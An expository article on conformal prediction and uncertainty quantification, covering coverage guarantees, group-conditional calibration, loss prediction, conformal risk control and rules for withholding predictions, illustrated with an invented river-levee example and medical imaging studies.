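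Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that the method typically gave narrower intervals than a close rival. Angelopoulos and Bates also prefer it to scaled errors when the user can train a quantile model, since a standard deviation may not be proportional to the quantiles the interval needs.

The single correction q controls the total number of misses but not which side they fall on, so all of them could be floods above the upper end. To prevent this, the user can calibrate each end separately, with a miss rate of 5% on each side. In the experiments by Romano and colleagues, this increased the average width of the network's intervals from 1.40 to 1.58. The levee crew needs only the upper end and could calibrate that alone, with y − U(x) as the score.

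### Why coverage cannot hold for every input

The guarantee applies only to average coverage, so the intervals can still miss the outcome on every storm day. Methods that adapt the interval's width usually make coverage more even. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) compared conformal methods on 12 regression datasets. The methods designed to even out coverage across inputs came closest to doing so, though often with larger intervals, but none can guarantee the same coverage for every input.

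If a method guaranteed 90% coverage for every exact combination of rainfall, upstream flow and soil moisture, whatever the distribution of the data, its intervals would have infinite expected width. Suppose the peak is always 50 m in a tiny region around one combination. If the region is small enough, even thousands of records will almost certainly include no case from it, so the method produces the same interval as it would if the region were ordinary. To meet the guarantee, that interval must contain 50 m with a probability of about 90%. The same is true of 60 m, 500 m and every other level.

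Barber and colleagues give an example of a method that achieves 90% coverage without using the data. It reports the entire number line 90% of the time and an empty interval the other 10%.

The impossibility does not apply to inputs that recur exactly, such as a yes-or-no entry for ice on the river, because the records can contain many cases with the same value. Users can also assume that similar inputs have similar distributions of outcomes. Some methods then approach 90% coverage at each input as data accumulate, but how close they are after a given number of cases depends on whether the assumption is right.

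### Coverage within groups

A more practical requirement is coverage within a limited number of groups that the user chooses in advance. If the groups do not overlap, Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each one separately. For example, it sets the threshold for storm days using only the errors on earlier storm days. The rank argument then applies within each group.

The groups can also depend on which kinds of input are missing, as in *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities*. For the river, this would mean a separate threshold for days when the upstream gauge is out of order. Groups with too few calibration cases get infinite intervals, which at least makes the lack of data obvious, whereas merging them with a larger group would hide it.

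Aldirawi and Guo (2026) proved in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that small groups are a problem for any fixed rule that relies only on the group's own data. Suppose a rule produces a finite interval after eight storms that the model forecast perfectly. A set of nine storms might include those eight and one extreme storm with a peak outside that interval. If each of the nine is equally likely to be the new one, there is a 1/9 (11%) chance that the new storm is the extreme one, which exceeds the permitted miss rate of 10%. To do better, the user has to borrow information from other groups or make assumptions about the storms.

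Groups just above the minimum tend to get wider intervals than they need. With 15 storms, k is 15, so the threshold is the largest error and coverage is 15/16, or 94%. The second largest error would give 14/16, or 87.5%, which is too low.

Overlapping groups make calibration harder. A single day can have a storm, ice on the river and a broken gauge. Ten yes-or-no properties like these would divide the records into 1,024 combinations, most nearly empty. A simple solution is to calibrate each of the ten groups as a whole and give a new case the widest interval from any group it belongs to. This guarantees coverage in every group but can make intervals wider than necessary. Aldirawi and Guo also tried calibrating the combined prediction directly, which sometimes gave narrower intervals, but neither approach was better in all their experiments.

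Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, let the threshold depend on all the groups a case belongs to. They fit a quantile regression that predicts the scores from group membership, and they include the new case in the fit with each outcome it might have. An earlier method fitted the regression to the calibration cases alone, and its coverage could be much too low even with fairly large samples. For the new method, coverage in a group is at least 1 − α and at most

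1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share of all cases).

With 999 calibration cases and five groups, a group that makes up 10% of cases has between 90% and 95% coverage. For a group that makes up 1%, the formula's upper limit on coverage is above 100%, so it does not rule out extremely wide intervals.

In simulations with four overlapping groups, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) found accurate coverage in each group for both this method and a newer one. Plain split conformal prediction did worse. But all of these methods protect only the groups the user defines. Gibbs and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where intervals for how strongly a compound binds to its target can have the right average coverage and still be too narrow for the most promising compounds. A chemist would have to define those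 compounds as a group before calibration.

### How coverage depends on the calibration set

The 90% guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the user might have drawn. The user draws only one set, which fixes the threshold and therefore the share of future peaks that the intervals will contain. If the 19 calibration peaks happened to be easy to forecast, the threshold is too low, and the intervals will contain fewer than 90% of future peaks until the user replaces it.

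The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Replace each calibration error with the share of all possible errors that are smaller. If the cases are independent and have no ties, the resulting numbers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage of the finished intervals equals the k-th smallest of them, which follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives. For the river, this is Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of

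√(18 × 2 / (20² × 21)) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

The true coverage of the river intervals has about an 8% chance of being below 80%. The standard deviation of coverage falls to 3.0 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and to 0.9 with 999. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often an unlucky calibration set occurs. The lower tail may matter more in high-risk uses. For example, a city with one levee and one set of thresholds does not benefit when other cities have better calibration sets.

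With few cases, the user can guard against an unlucky sample by choosing a higher rank than the formula requires. If the river forecaster takes the largest of the 19 errors, average coverage rises to 95%, and the chance that true coverage is below 90% falls from 42% to 0.9¹⁹, or 14%. With 29 cases, using the largest error brings that chance below 5%. However, choosing a higher rank widens the interval, from ±0.60 m to ±0.85 m in the example with 19 errors.

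These figures assume independent cases. Nineteen readings from the same flood contain much less information than readings from 19 separate floods, because anything unusual about that flood affects all the errors. The number of separate events is then a better measure of sample size than the number of readings.

### Testing coverage on new cases

The calibration cases cannot also be used to test the interval. The threshold is set to be at least as large as 18 of the 19 river errors, so coverage on the calibration set would be 95% no matter how the model performs on new peaks. The user needs a third set of cases that were not used for training or calibration.

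Measured coverage also varies by chance. If true coverage is 90%, the standard error of measured coverage on m independent test cases is √(0.9 × 0.1/m), which is 1.6 percentage points for 365 days and 7.7 points for 15 storms. Covering only 12 of 15 storms, or 80%, is weak evidence of a problem, since intervals with true coverage of 90% would cover 12 or fewer about 18% of the time.

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking the software by randomly splitting the held-out data into calibration and test cases many times and averaging the coverage. Saving the scores avoids rerunning the model for each split. An average clearly different from 90% indicates an error in the code. But random splits mix old and recent cases, so this check cannot reveal drift.

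The next test is to check coverage within groups, such as storm days or patients over 80. Angelopoulos and Bates also suggest grouping cases by the width of their intervals. If the widest quarter of the intervals contain 98% of their outcomes and the narrowest quarter only 75%, the model exaggerates differences between easy and hard cases. A user who gives more weight to predictions with narrow intervals would then rely most on the group whose intervals miss too often.

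Looking for the worst group can produce false alarms. Suppose the intervals have exactly 90% coverage everywhere, and the user tests ten separate groups of 20 cases each. The chance that at least one group shows coverage of 80% or less is 76%. Surprisingly low coverage in a small group therefore needs confirmation on fresh cases before anyone acts on it.

Braun and colleagues showed how badly common tests can fail when nobody knows which groups matter. They simulated data with eight input variables, only one of which affected the size of the noise. One set of intervals had a constant width, so its coverage was too high for some input values and too low for others, differing from 90% by 9.8 percentage points on average. A second set used the true quantiles and had 90% coverage for every input value. The table shows the results of several tests with 1,500 test cases.

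| Test | Constant-width intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap from 90% across clusters of similar inputs | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Coverage in the worst cluster | 87% | 88% |
| Coverage in the worst slice of the input space | 74% | 79% |
| Average gap estimated with a classifier | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |

The clusters hardly distinguished the two sets, because the algorithm grouped cases by all eight inputs and each cluster mixed easy and hard ones. The search for the worst slice flagged the bad intervals, but it flagged the ideal ones similarly. Grouping by width could not help with the constant-width intervals, because they all fell into one group.

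The last row is the test Braun and colleagues propose. The user trains a classifier to predict from the inputs whether an interval will contain the outcome, then evaluates it on cases it did not train on. If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can do better on average than predicting 90% each time. For the version in the table, the classifier only has to sort cases by whether their coverage is above or below 90%. If actual coverage is 98% for half the cases and 82% for the other half, the estimated gap is 8 points.

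A weak classifier misses some of the variation, so on average the estimate cannot exceed the true gap. A large value is therefore good evidence of uneven coverage, but a value near zero may only mean that the classifier was too weak or had too few cases. On eight real datasets, a fast boosted-tree classifier recovered on average 69% of the largest gap any classifier found, compared with 34% for clusters.

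For the levee, coverage above the 90% target can lead to unnecessary sandbagging, while coverage below it can lead to floods. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) therefore reports the two errors separately. It gives the share of cases with estimated coverage below the target and their average shortfall, as well as the share above the target and their average excess.

### Width and the interval score

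When a user compares two methods, one often has narrower intervals and the other has fewer misses. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) uses the Winkler score, also called the interval score, as its main criterion because the score penalizes both unnecessary width and misses. According to the paper, a narrow interval with too little coverage has no practical advantage for environmental risk.

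For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, and lower is better. Suppose the river level is 4.9 m. Day A's interval ends at 4.8 m, so it scores 1.2 + 20 × 0.1 = 3.2. Day B's wider interval contains 4.9 m, so its score is just its width, 2.7, which is better. If the level were 4.85 m, day A's interval would score 2.2 and be the better one, even though the outcome would still fall outside it.

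The score is proportional to the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends, so its average is lowest when the interval runs from the true 5% quantile to the true 95% quantile. Statisticians call a score "proper" when it rewards honest forecasts in this way.

A single outcome is weak evidence of which interval was right, so the user should average the score over many cases. The next table shows the expected scores if the peaks follow the normal distributions from the introduction, with standard deviations of 0.365 m for day A and 0.82 m for day B.

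| Actual uncertainty | Narrow interval, 3.6 to 4.8 m | Wide interval, 2.85 to 5.55 m |
|---|---|---|
| As on day A | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| As on day B | 5.6 | 3.4 |

The narrow interval is better on days like A, and the wide one is better on days like B. Using the narrow interval on a day like B is worse than using the wide one on a day like A, because the penalty for misses grows quickly.

Infinite intervals would make the average score infinite, so *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) averages the score over finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones separately. Users need both figures, since a method could improve its average by returning infinite intervals for the hardest cases. Similarly, when the user withholds some predictions, the choice of cases can by itself make the remaining intervals look narrow or accurate (Rubi and Katz, *Selective Prediction Intervals*, 2026).

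The interval score penalizes misses above and below the interval equally, so a one-sided version would suit the levee crew better. For an upper limit U with a 5% miss rate, this score is U plus 20 times any amount by which the peak exceeds U. If the peak is 4.9 m, day A's limit of 4.8 m scores 4.8 + 20 × 0.1 = 6.8, and day B's limit of 5.55 m scores 5.55. The factor of 20 comes from the 5% miss rate and doesn't depend on how much damage a flood would cause.

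## Estimating how large the loss from a prediction will be

An interval in meters doesn't measure how much damage an error could do. In the invented river example, a forecast that is 0.5 m too low does no damage if the river peaks at 4.2 m instead of the predicted 3.7 m, because the levee is 5.0 m high. With the same error, a river forecast to peak at 4.7 m peaks at 5.2 m and overtops the levee, and the flood costs €1 million.

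The loss also depends on who is using the prediction. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) points out that organizations often use models that someone else trained, for tasks and losses the developer did not have in mind. An estimate of the loss can help these users decide which predictions to check and where to collect more data.

The estimate can come from the model's own probabilities, a second model trained on the first one's past losses, or a conformal upper bound that uses the loss as the score.

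### The model's own estimate

Users can estimate the loss from a prediction with any model that predicts probabilities. For example, the expected loss of €14,000 from doing nothing on day A was calculated from the predicted 1.4% chance of a flood. The model needs no additional training, and the user can redo the calculation for a different loss, such as the damage to a field outside the levee.

The calculation is simplest for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a riverside road will stay dry. The outcome is 1 if the road stays dry and 0 if it floods, and the loss is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The loss is then 0.01 if the road stays dry and 0.81 if it floods. If 90% is the right probability, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. More generally, if the right probability is p, the expected loss is p(1 − p).

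This estimate can be far off if the probability is wrong. Suppose the river has ice on a third of the days with a 90% forecast, and the road stays dry on only 70% of those icy days. The average loss on icy days is then 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, almost three times the model's estimate. If the road stays dry on all the other days, the loss on each is 0.01.

Neither problem shows up in the averages. Over all these days, the road stays dry 90% of the time and the average loss is 0.09, as the model's probabilities imply. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The road model is calibrated. A model that gave the overall average every day would also be calibrated, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes, but its forecasts would never distinguish a dangerous day from a safe one.

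### A second model trained on past losses

To find the icy days, the user can apply the first model to labelled cases it did not train on, record its losses, and train a second model to predict those losses. If the second model's inputs include ice cover, it can learn to predict a loss of 0.25 on icy days and 0.01 on the others. The loss can be anything the user can calculate once the outcome is known, including a repair bill.

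A second model that receives only the first model's probability cannot separate icy days from ice-free ones. It can learn more from the original inputs, the first model's internal features, or information that the first model never had. For example, a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere could give the second model its patients' medical histories.

The two models can also learn together. Gurevich and Stuke (2017), in *Pairing an arbitrary regressor with an artificial neural network estimating aleatoric uncertainty*, trained one network to make predictions and another to estimate how certain they were. In the simplest version, the two networks minimize

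L · z − log z,

where L is the first network's loss on a training case and z is the certainty, a positive number from the second network. Over similar cases, the sum is lowest when z is 1 divided by their average loss. If the average loss is 0.25, z should be 4, and the user recovers the loss as 1/z. When L is the squared error and z = 1/σ², the formula is twice the Gaussian loss that trains a network to predict its own variance.

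The general version works with other losses too. It has a setting that reduces the influence of noisy cases on the first network, which can then fit the cleaner cases better. Overfitting would make the loss estimates too low, so Gurevich and Stuke suggest using ensembles of such pairs to avoid it.

### When a second model can beat the first model's estimate

For yes-or-no outcomes, Gollakota and colleagues proved that a second model can improve on the first model's own loss estimate only if the first model's probabilities are wrong for a group of cases that the second model can identify. The reverse is also true, except for probabilities near 50%.

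A model without such groups is multicalibrated, which means that its probabilities are right within every group in a large collection and not just on average. The groups may overlap, and they may depend on both the inputs and the predicted probability. The multicalibration error is

max over c of |E[(y − p(x)) · c(x)]|,

where y is the outcome, p(x) is the predicted probability, and c is a function that gives each case a weight between −1 and 1. If c is 1 on icy days and 0 on all others, the expression is the share of icy days times the gap between the predicted and actual frequencies. Among days with a 90% forecast, that is 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.067.

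The link between losses and groups follows from a short equation. For the squared loss,

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p).

The left side of the equation is the error in the model's own loss estimate. The right side is the error in its probability, multiplied by a factor that can be calculated from p. If a second model can predict part of the left side, the errors in the probabilities follow a pattern. Conversely, anyone who knows such a pattern can use it to predict the loss. Other losses that reward honest probabilities satisfy the same kind of equation with a different factor.

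Let the second model's advantage be the reduction in mean squared error compared with the first model's own loss estimate. The theorem is

½ × largest advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage).

The weights c in this version are the differences between the second model's loss estimates and the first model's. The upper limit also assumes that the second model can blend the two estimates. In the road example, knowing about the ice gives an advantage of 0.0128, so the multicalibration error must lie between 0.0064 and 0.113. With these weights, it is 0.0128. The limits are far apart. For example, a multicalibration error of 0.1 guarantees an advantage of only 0.01, which may be hard to detect with few labelled cases.

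The exception arises because the factor 1 − 2p is zero when p is 50%. The squared loss is then 0.25 whether the road floods or not. A model that gives 50% every day estimates its loss perfectly, even if the road almost always stays dry. Gollakota and colleagues suggest checking several losses, each of which has this problem at a different probability.

The experiments testing the theory used two public datasets, one about credit card defaults and one about bank marketing. Calibration was measured in 13 groups of customers in one dataset and 15 in the other, based on features such as occupation, education and gender. Six types of model were trained, and four types of second model were used to predict their squared loss. The second models had a greater advantage when the first model was more poorly calibrated in its worst group.

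Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks were well calibrated, and a second model barely improved on their own estimates, even within groups. Naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees were poorly calibrated, and the second model tended to improve on their estimates most in the groups where their calibration was worst. These results agree with the theorem, but two datasets of bank customers are a narrow test.

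Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ran a similar experiment with image classifiers. They trained a network on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a small second network, which predicted from the first one's internal features whether its answer would be wrong. On an easy set with ten classes of image, the second network's advantage over the first network's own estimate hardly changed as the first network trained. On two harder sets, with 100 classes of image and 196 classes of car, that advantage grew substantially, but it did not grow when the estimate came from an ensemble of five networks instead of a single one.

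Temperature scaling, which makes all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme with a single adjustment, did not prevent this growth. This is expected, since a single adjustment cannot correct errors that differ from group to group. But Rabanser and Papernot report only the change in advantage since the first round of training, so the flat curves for ensembles do not prove that a second network had no advantage over them.

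### Using a loss predictor to repair the model

A loss predictor that beats the model's own estimate also shows where the model needs correcting. In the road example, the user can compare the two estimates, see that they differ on icy days, and change the forecast to 70% on those days and 100% on the others. The average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.21 on icy days and from 0.01 to zero on the rest, or from 0.09 to 0.07 overall. The model's own estimate is then correct, since 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on icy days, so the loss predictor can no longer improve on it. The remaining loss comes from noise that ice cover cannot explain.

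Gollakota and colleagues therefore recommend loss prediction as a practical check for multicalibration, because standard regression software can do it. They also conclude that when a network predicts both an outcome and its own loss, training should continue if the loss output is much better than the loss estimate implied by the probabilities, because the probabilities can still improve.

A user can often correct a model's predictions without retraining the model. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) corrected COMPAS scores, which predict whether defendants will reoffend and inform bail decisions in the United States. Angelopoulos used a linear regression on 1,000 cases to estimate how the scores' errors depended on race and sex, then added the estimated correction to each score. This nearly eliminated the average error in all five overlapping groups.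 The corrected scores may still not be multicalibrated, because they could be too high for low-risk men and too low for high-risk men.

A separate loss predictor remains useful when the user cannot change the predictions, or when the first model provides no probabilities to calculate a loss from. For instance, Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images, includes a component that predicts how well each outline overlaps with the correct one.

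### An upper bound on the loss

An expected loss of €14,000 can mean a certain loss of €14,000 or a 1.4% chance of €1 million in flood damage. Some users would rather know a bound that the loss will probably not exceed. Conformal prediction provides one if the user uses the loss itself as the score. With 19 calibration cases, the 90% bound is again the 18th smallest score.

This bound can be useless for rare disasters. If one of the 19 cases was a flood and the others caused no damage, the 18th smallest loss is €0. The guarantee still holds, but all the damage occurs in the 10% of cases that it leaves out. The city would need a much lower miss rate, and therefore many more calibration cases.

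The method is better suited to losses that vary gradually, such as the error in a medical image. An MRI scan is faster if the scanner takes only some of the usual measurements and a neural network reconstructs the image. The loss is the difference between this reconstruction and the image from a full scan, which the hospital does not have for a new patient. *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025) calculates 95% upper bounds on this loss for knee scans. It measures the loss with DISTS, a score that agreed well with radiologists' ratings in an earlier study.

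A simple version of their method gives every image the same bound. To adapt the bound to each image, they used another network to generate 32 plausible versions of the true image and measured how far the reconstruction was from each. They took the 95th percentile of these differences as a first estimate of the bound, then corrected it on the calibration set.

A simulated scanner started with a sixteenth of the usual measurements and doubled the number until the bound on DISTS fell below 0.16. With the fixed bound, the scanner always needed half the measurements. With the adaptive bound, it needed a quarter or less for more than 80% of images, and the average speedup was about fourfold instead of twofold.

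The bounds held for 95% of all images at each scanning speed, but for only 93.2% of images at the point where the scanner stopped. The guarantee covers all images at a given speed, while the scanner stops only when the bound is low. A bound can be low because the image is good or because the estimate is too optimistic, so stopping on a low bound can select for estimates that are too optimistic. The effect was small here, and it did not appear when Wen and colleagues used a different quality measure. A hospital should still test the bounds separately on the scans it would accept. It should also test them on new patients, since the 2,188 images came from only 100 knees, and the random splits seem to have put images of the same knee in both the calibration and test sets.

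The same approach works for segmentation, in which a model marks a structure such as an organ in a medical image. *Conformal Performance Range Prediction for Segmentation Output Quality Control* (2024) gives a 90% range for the unknown overlap between the model's outline and the correct one. It scales past errors by a predicted spread to get this range. *ConfIC-RCA* (2025) also estimates this overlap with conformal prediction.

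### Keeping the average loss under a limit

Conformal risk control sets a threshold so that the average loss stays below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for decisions that the user can make more cautious by raising a single number λ. For the levee, λ could be a safety margin that the crew adds to the forecast when it decides how high to build the barriers. Let the loss be the share of houses that flood, which can only fall as the margin rises. The user chooses the smallest λ for which

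(n/(n + 1)) · R̂ + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Here n is the number of calibration cases, R̂ is the average loss that λ would have produced on them, B is the largest possible loss, and α is the limit on the average loss. With n = 999, B = 1 and α = 0.05, the condition becomes 0.999 · R̂ + 0.001 ≤ 0.05, so R̂ can be at most about 0.049.

The term B/(n + 1) assumes that the new case has the largest possible loss. If the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α under this assumption, it is at most α whatever the new case's loss is. The user cannot know the smallest margin that would keep the average of the n + 1 actual losses within this limit, but the chosen margin is at least as large. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so its expected loss at the unknown margin is at most α. A larger margin cannot increase the loss, so the limit also holds for the chosen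 margin.

If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the procedure reduces to split conformal prediction. For any loss, the minimum number of calibration cases is B/α − 1, where B is the largest possible loss and α is the highest acceptable average loss (*Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks*, 2026). With exactly that many cases, the measured loss would have to be zero. If a flood costs €1 million and the city wants to lose at most €1,000 a day on average, it needs at least 999 calibration days.

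The choice of loss also determines whether the result is usable. *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (2024) examines models that assign each pixel in an image to a class, such as road or pedestrian, and can list several classes for uncertain pixels. A pixel is wrong if its list omits the true class. If one wrong pixel makes the whole image count as a miss, the model must list almost every class for almost every pixel to be safe. Using the share of wrong pixels as the loss avoids this.

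Angelopoulos and colleagues used a graded loss to find polyps in images of the gut. Their model gave each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, and the loss was the share of the polyp's pixels that the procedure did not mark. They set a limit of 10% on the average loss, calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on 781 others. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, the average loss on the test images had a mean of 9.87% and a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, the average loss exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits. This is consistent with the guarantee, which, like the coverage guarantee, holds on average over calibration sets.

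The guarantee also does not limit the loss for a single patient. An average loss of 10% could mean that the procedure misses a tenth of every polyp, or that it completely misses one polyp in ten and finds the whole of each of the others. A doctor would probably consider the second result much worse. Even when the guarantee holds, the average loss could exceed 10% for a particular group, such as small polyps.

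If large individual losses matter most, the user can limit how often they occur. For example, the loss can be 1 when the procedure misses more than half of a polyp and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05, the chance of such a miss is then at most 5%, again on average over patients and calibration sets. Another method, Learn then Test, keeps the average loss on new cases within the limit with a chosen confidence, such as 90%, to protect against an unrepresentative calibration set. In Angelopoulos's experiments, it tended to be more cautious than conformal risk control.

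Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as λ increases. The loss can rise if the city includes the cost of the barriers, because a larger margin reduces flood damage but makes the barriers more expensive. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed a loss that sometimes rises with λ and whose average came arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever limit was set for that average. One remedy is to replace the loss at each margin with the highest loss at that margin or any larger one. This restores the guarantee, but it assigns every margin a loss at least as large as the cost of the highest barrier the city might build.

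*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains that taking the maximum of the average loss, instead of each case's loss, gives a lower curve. But Angelopoulos and colleagues could prove only that this version stays within the limit as the calibration set becomes infinitely large.

Angelopoulos later showed that the original procedure can still work if adding or removing one calibration case hardly changes the resulting loss. The user estimates this change by resampling the calibration set and lowers the limit accordingly. In another polyp experiment, the loss was the share of marked pixels that were outside the polyp, which can rise or fall as the procedure marks fewer pixels. With 500 calibration images, the limit needed to be only 0.007 percentage points lower. The resampling estimate has no proven guarantee.

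## Deciding when to withhold a prediction entirely

After estimating the expected loss from relying on a prediction, the user should withhold the prediction if that loss is greater than the loss from getting an answer another way. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), by C. K. Chow, describes this as the best rule.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and a referral costs c. If the most likely answer has a probability of p, the expected loss of giving it is 1 − p. The user should therefore abstain when

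p ≤ 1 − c,

which is the form the rule takes in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). With c = 0.2, the user should accept an answer with a probability of 90% and refer one with a probability of 70%. No other rule has a lower average cost, because this one picks the cheaper option in every case. The cost can also differ between cases, for instance if an engineer is harder to reach at night.

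In the invented river example, suppose a referral costs €20,000 on average, including the engineer's time and the consequences of the engineer's decision. On day A, the cheapest action based on the forecast is to do nothing, with an expected loss of about €14,000. This is less than the cost of a referral, so the crew should use the forecast. On day B, the cheapest action is to send the crew out for €50,000, which is more than the cost of a referral, so the engineer should decide instead.

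If the loss is squared error and a point forecast is the true mean, the expected loss is the variance of the outcome, which is 0.13 m² on day A and 0.67 m² on day B. If interval widths are also proportional to the standard deviation, Chow's rule amounts to withholding the predictions with the widest intervals. This is the theoretical case for the common rule "abstain if the interval is wide".

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule depends on correct probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The road model from the previous section gave a 90% chance of a dry road on icy days, when the road stayed dry only 70% of the time. With c = 0.2, the user would accept those forecasts, although referring them would give a lower expected loss. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's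 rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The user could then require a higher probability to accept "dry" than to accept "flooded".

Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019), in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees*, changed the rule to make it stricter for unfamiliar cases. Their training method aims to accept a case only if

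expected loss < δ − λ/p(x),

where δ is the cost of abstaining, p(x) is the density of cases with similar inputs, and λ is a setting that they tune on data. With δ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the highest acceptable loss is 0.9 where the density is 0.1 and 0.5 where it is 0.02. At a density of 0.01 or less, the model always abstains, however small the loss appears to be. This adds some protection against model uncertainty, which the model's own loss estimate may leave out.

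### Error against acceptance rate

Many organizations cannot estimate the cost of a referral, but they can sort held-out cases from most to least certain and calculate the average error among the accepted cases at each acceptance rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, and 70 of those errors are among the 700 most certain predictions. Withholding the other 300 predictions reduces the error rate among those accepted from 20% to 10%.

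The user must then choose a point on this curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) discusses two alternatives to setting a cost. The user can set a maximum error rate and accept as many cases as that limit allows, or set an acceptance rate and minimize the error. The second suits an organization that can refer only a fixed number of cases. If the engineer can review 36 forecasts a year, the threshold is the uncertainty level that about 10% of held-out days exceed.

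A budget still implies how much expected loss justifies a review. If the least uncertain forecast that the engineer reviews has an expected loss of €500, and a review costs €2,000, the budget is too large. Referrals also tend to cluster, so most of the 36 uncertain days may fall in the same stormy month, when the engineer has the least time.

A threshold set from a small sample can produce an acceptance rate far from the target. Rubi and Katz tried to accept 90% of the cases in a test that estimated children's bone age from 200 hand radiographs. They accepted only 68%, and when they aimed for 30%, they accepted none. With about 34,000 test images of faces, the acceptance rate came within about one percentage point of the target.

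The curve also shows how much a better ranking could achieve. In the example with 200 errors, a perfect ranking would put all of them last. The error rate would be zero up to an acceptance rate of 80%, and 11% at an acceptance rate of 90%. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between this ideal and the actual curve the selective classification gap, and they trace it to five causes:

- noise that makes some cases unpredictable
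- a model too simple for the task
- a confidence score that ranks cases in the wrong order
- chance variation in small samples
- imperfect training or a change in the data

In experiments, larger networks had smaller gaps. The gap grew on images that human labelers disagreed about, on artificially corrupted images, and on cancer scans from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

Recalibrating the probabilities does little to close the gap. If a correction lowers 90% to 80% and 70% to 60%, the order of the cases stays the same, so the user withholds the same ones. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. In tests on images from 100 classes, it made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap about the same, while ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most. Recalibration still matters to someone who uses Chow's rule, which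 compares a probability with a threshold based on how bad an error is relative to withholding, much more than to someone who always refers the least certain 10%.

Language models also produce answers that a user might prefer them to withhold. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests these models, takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. This rate leaves out correct answers, so it differs from the share of answers that are wrong. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 10 has a rate of 50%, but 11% of its answers are wrong. A model that answers 20 correctly, answers 8 wrongly and declines 72 has a rate of 10%, but 29% of its answers are wrong.

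### Abstaining when the interval contains a decision threshold

Another rule is to abstain when the interval includes values that call for different actions. The crew would therefore use the forecast on day A and leave the decision to the engineer on day B, when the interval extends above the top of the levee.

The interval's coverage should depend on how much the crew costs relative to a flood. A central 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of a peak above its upper end. Since the crew costs 5% as much as a flood, the upper end exceeds 5.0 m on exactly the days when doing nothing has a higher expected cost than sandbagging. If a flood cost €10 million, a 0.5% chance of flooding would justify sending the crew. The 90% interval on day A would then be misleading, because it ends at 4.8 m even though the chance of a flood is 1.4%. A 99% interval would extend to 5.14 m and lead to a referral.

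In *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)*, Li and Engelhard (2026) tested the rule on predictions of death in hospital. They trained four types of model on data from the first 24 hours of 38,131 intensive-care stays and tested them on another 16,342. They retrained each model on 300 random resamples of the training data and used the middle 90% of the predicted risks as the interval. The rule flagged a patient if the whole interval was above a chosen risk threshold and withheld the prediction if the interval contained the threshold. The table shows the results for a threshold of 20%, including the shares of patients flagged before and after the rule withheld predictions.

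| Model | Withheld, patients who died | Withheld, survivors | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 12.0% | 4.9% | 34.3% → 33.3% | 7.8% → 5.8% |
| Random forest | 29.1% | 11.5% | 43.7% → 41.0% | 8.2% → 4.4% |
| Boosted trees | 45.3% | 18.6% | 49.9% → 46.3% | 9.3% → 3.2% |
| Neural network | 62.1% | 28.3% | 48.5% → 43.8% | 10.2% → 1.6% |

Withholding predictions reduced false alarms but slightly reduced the share of deaths that each model flagged among patients whose predictions were kept, probably because higher risk estimates had wider intervals, so the rule withheld many correct warnings. With a threshold of 10.6%, the average death rate in the training data, the share of deaths flagged rose for all four models. At this threshold, the rule withheld almost half of the neural network's predictions.

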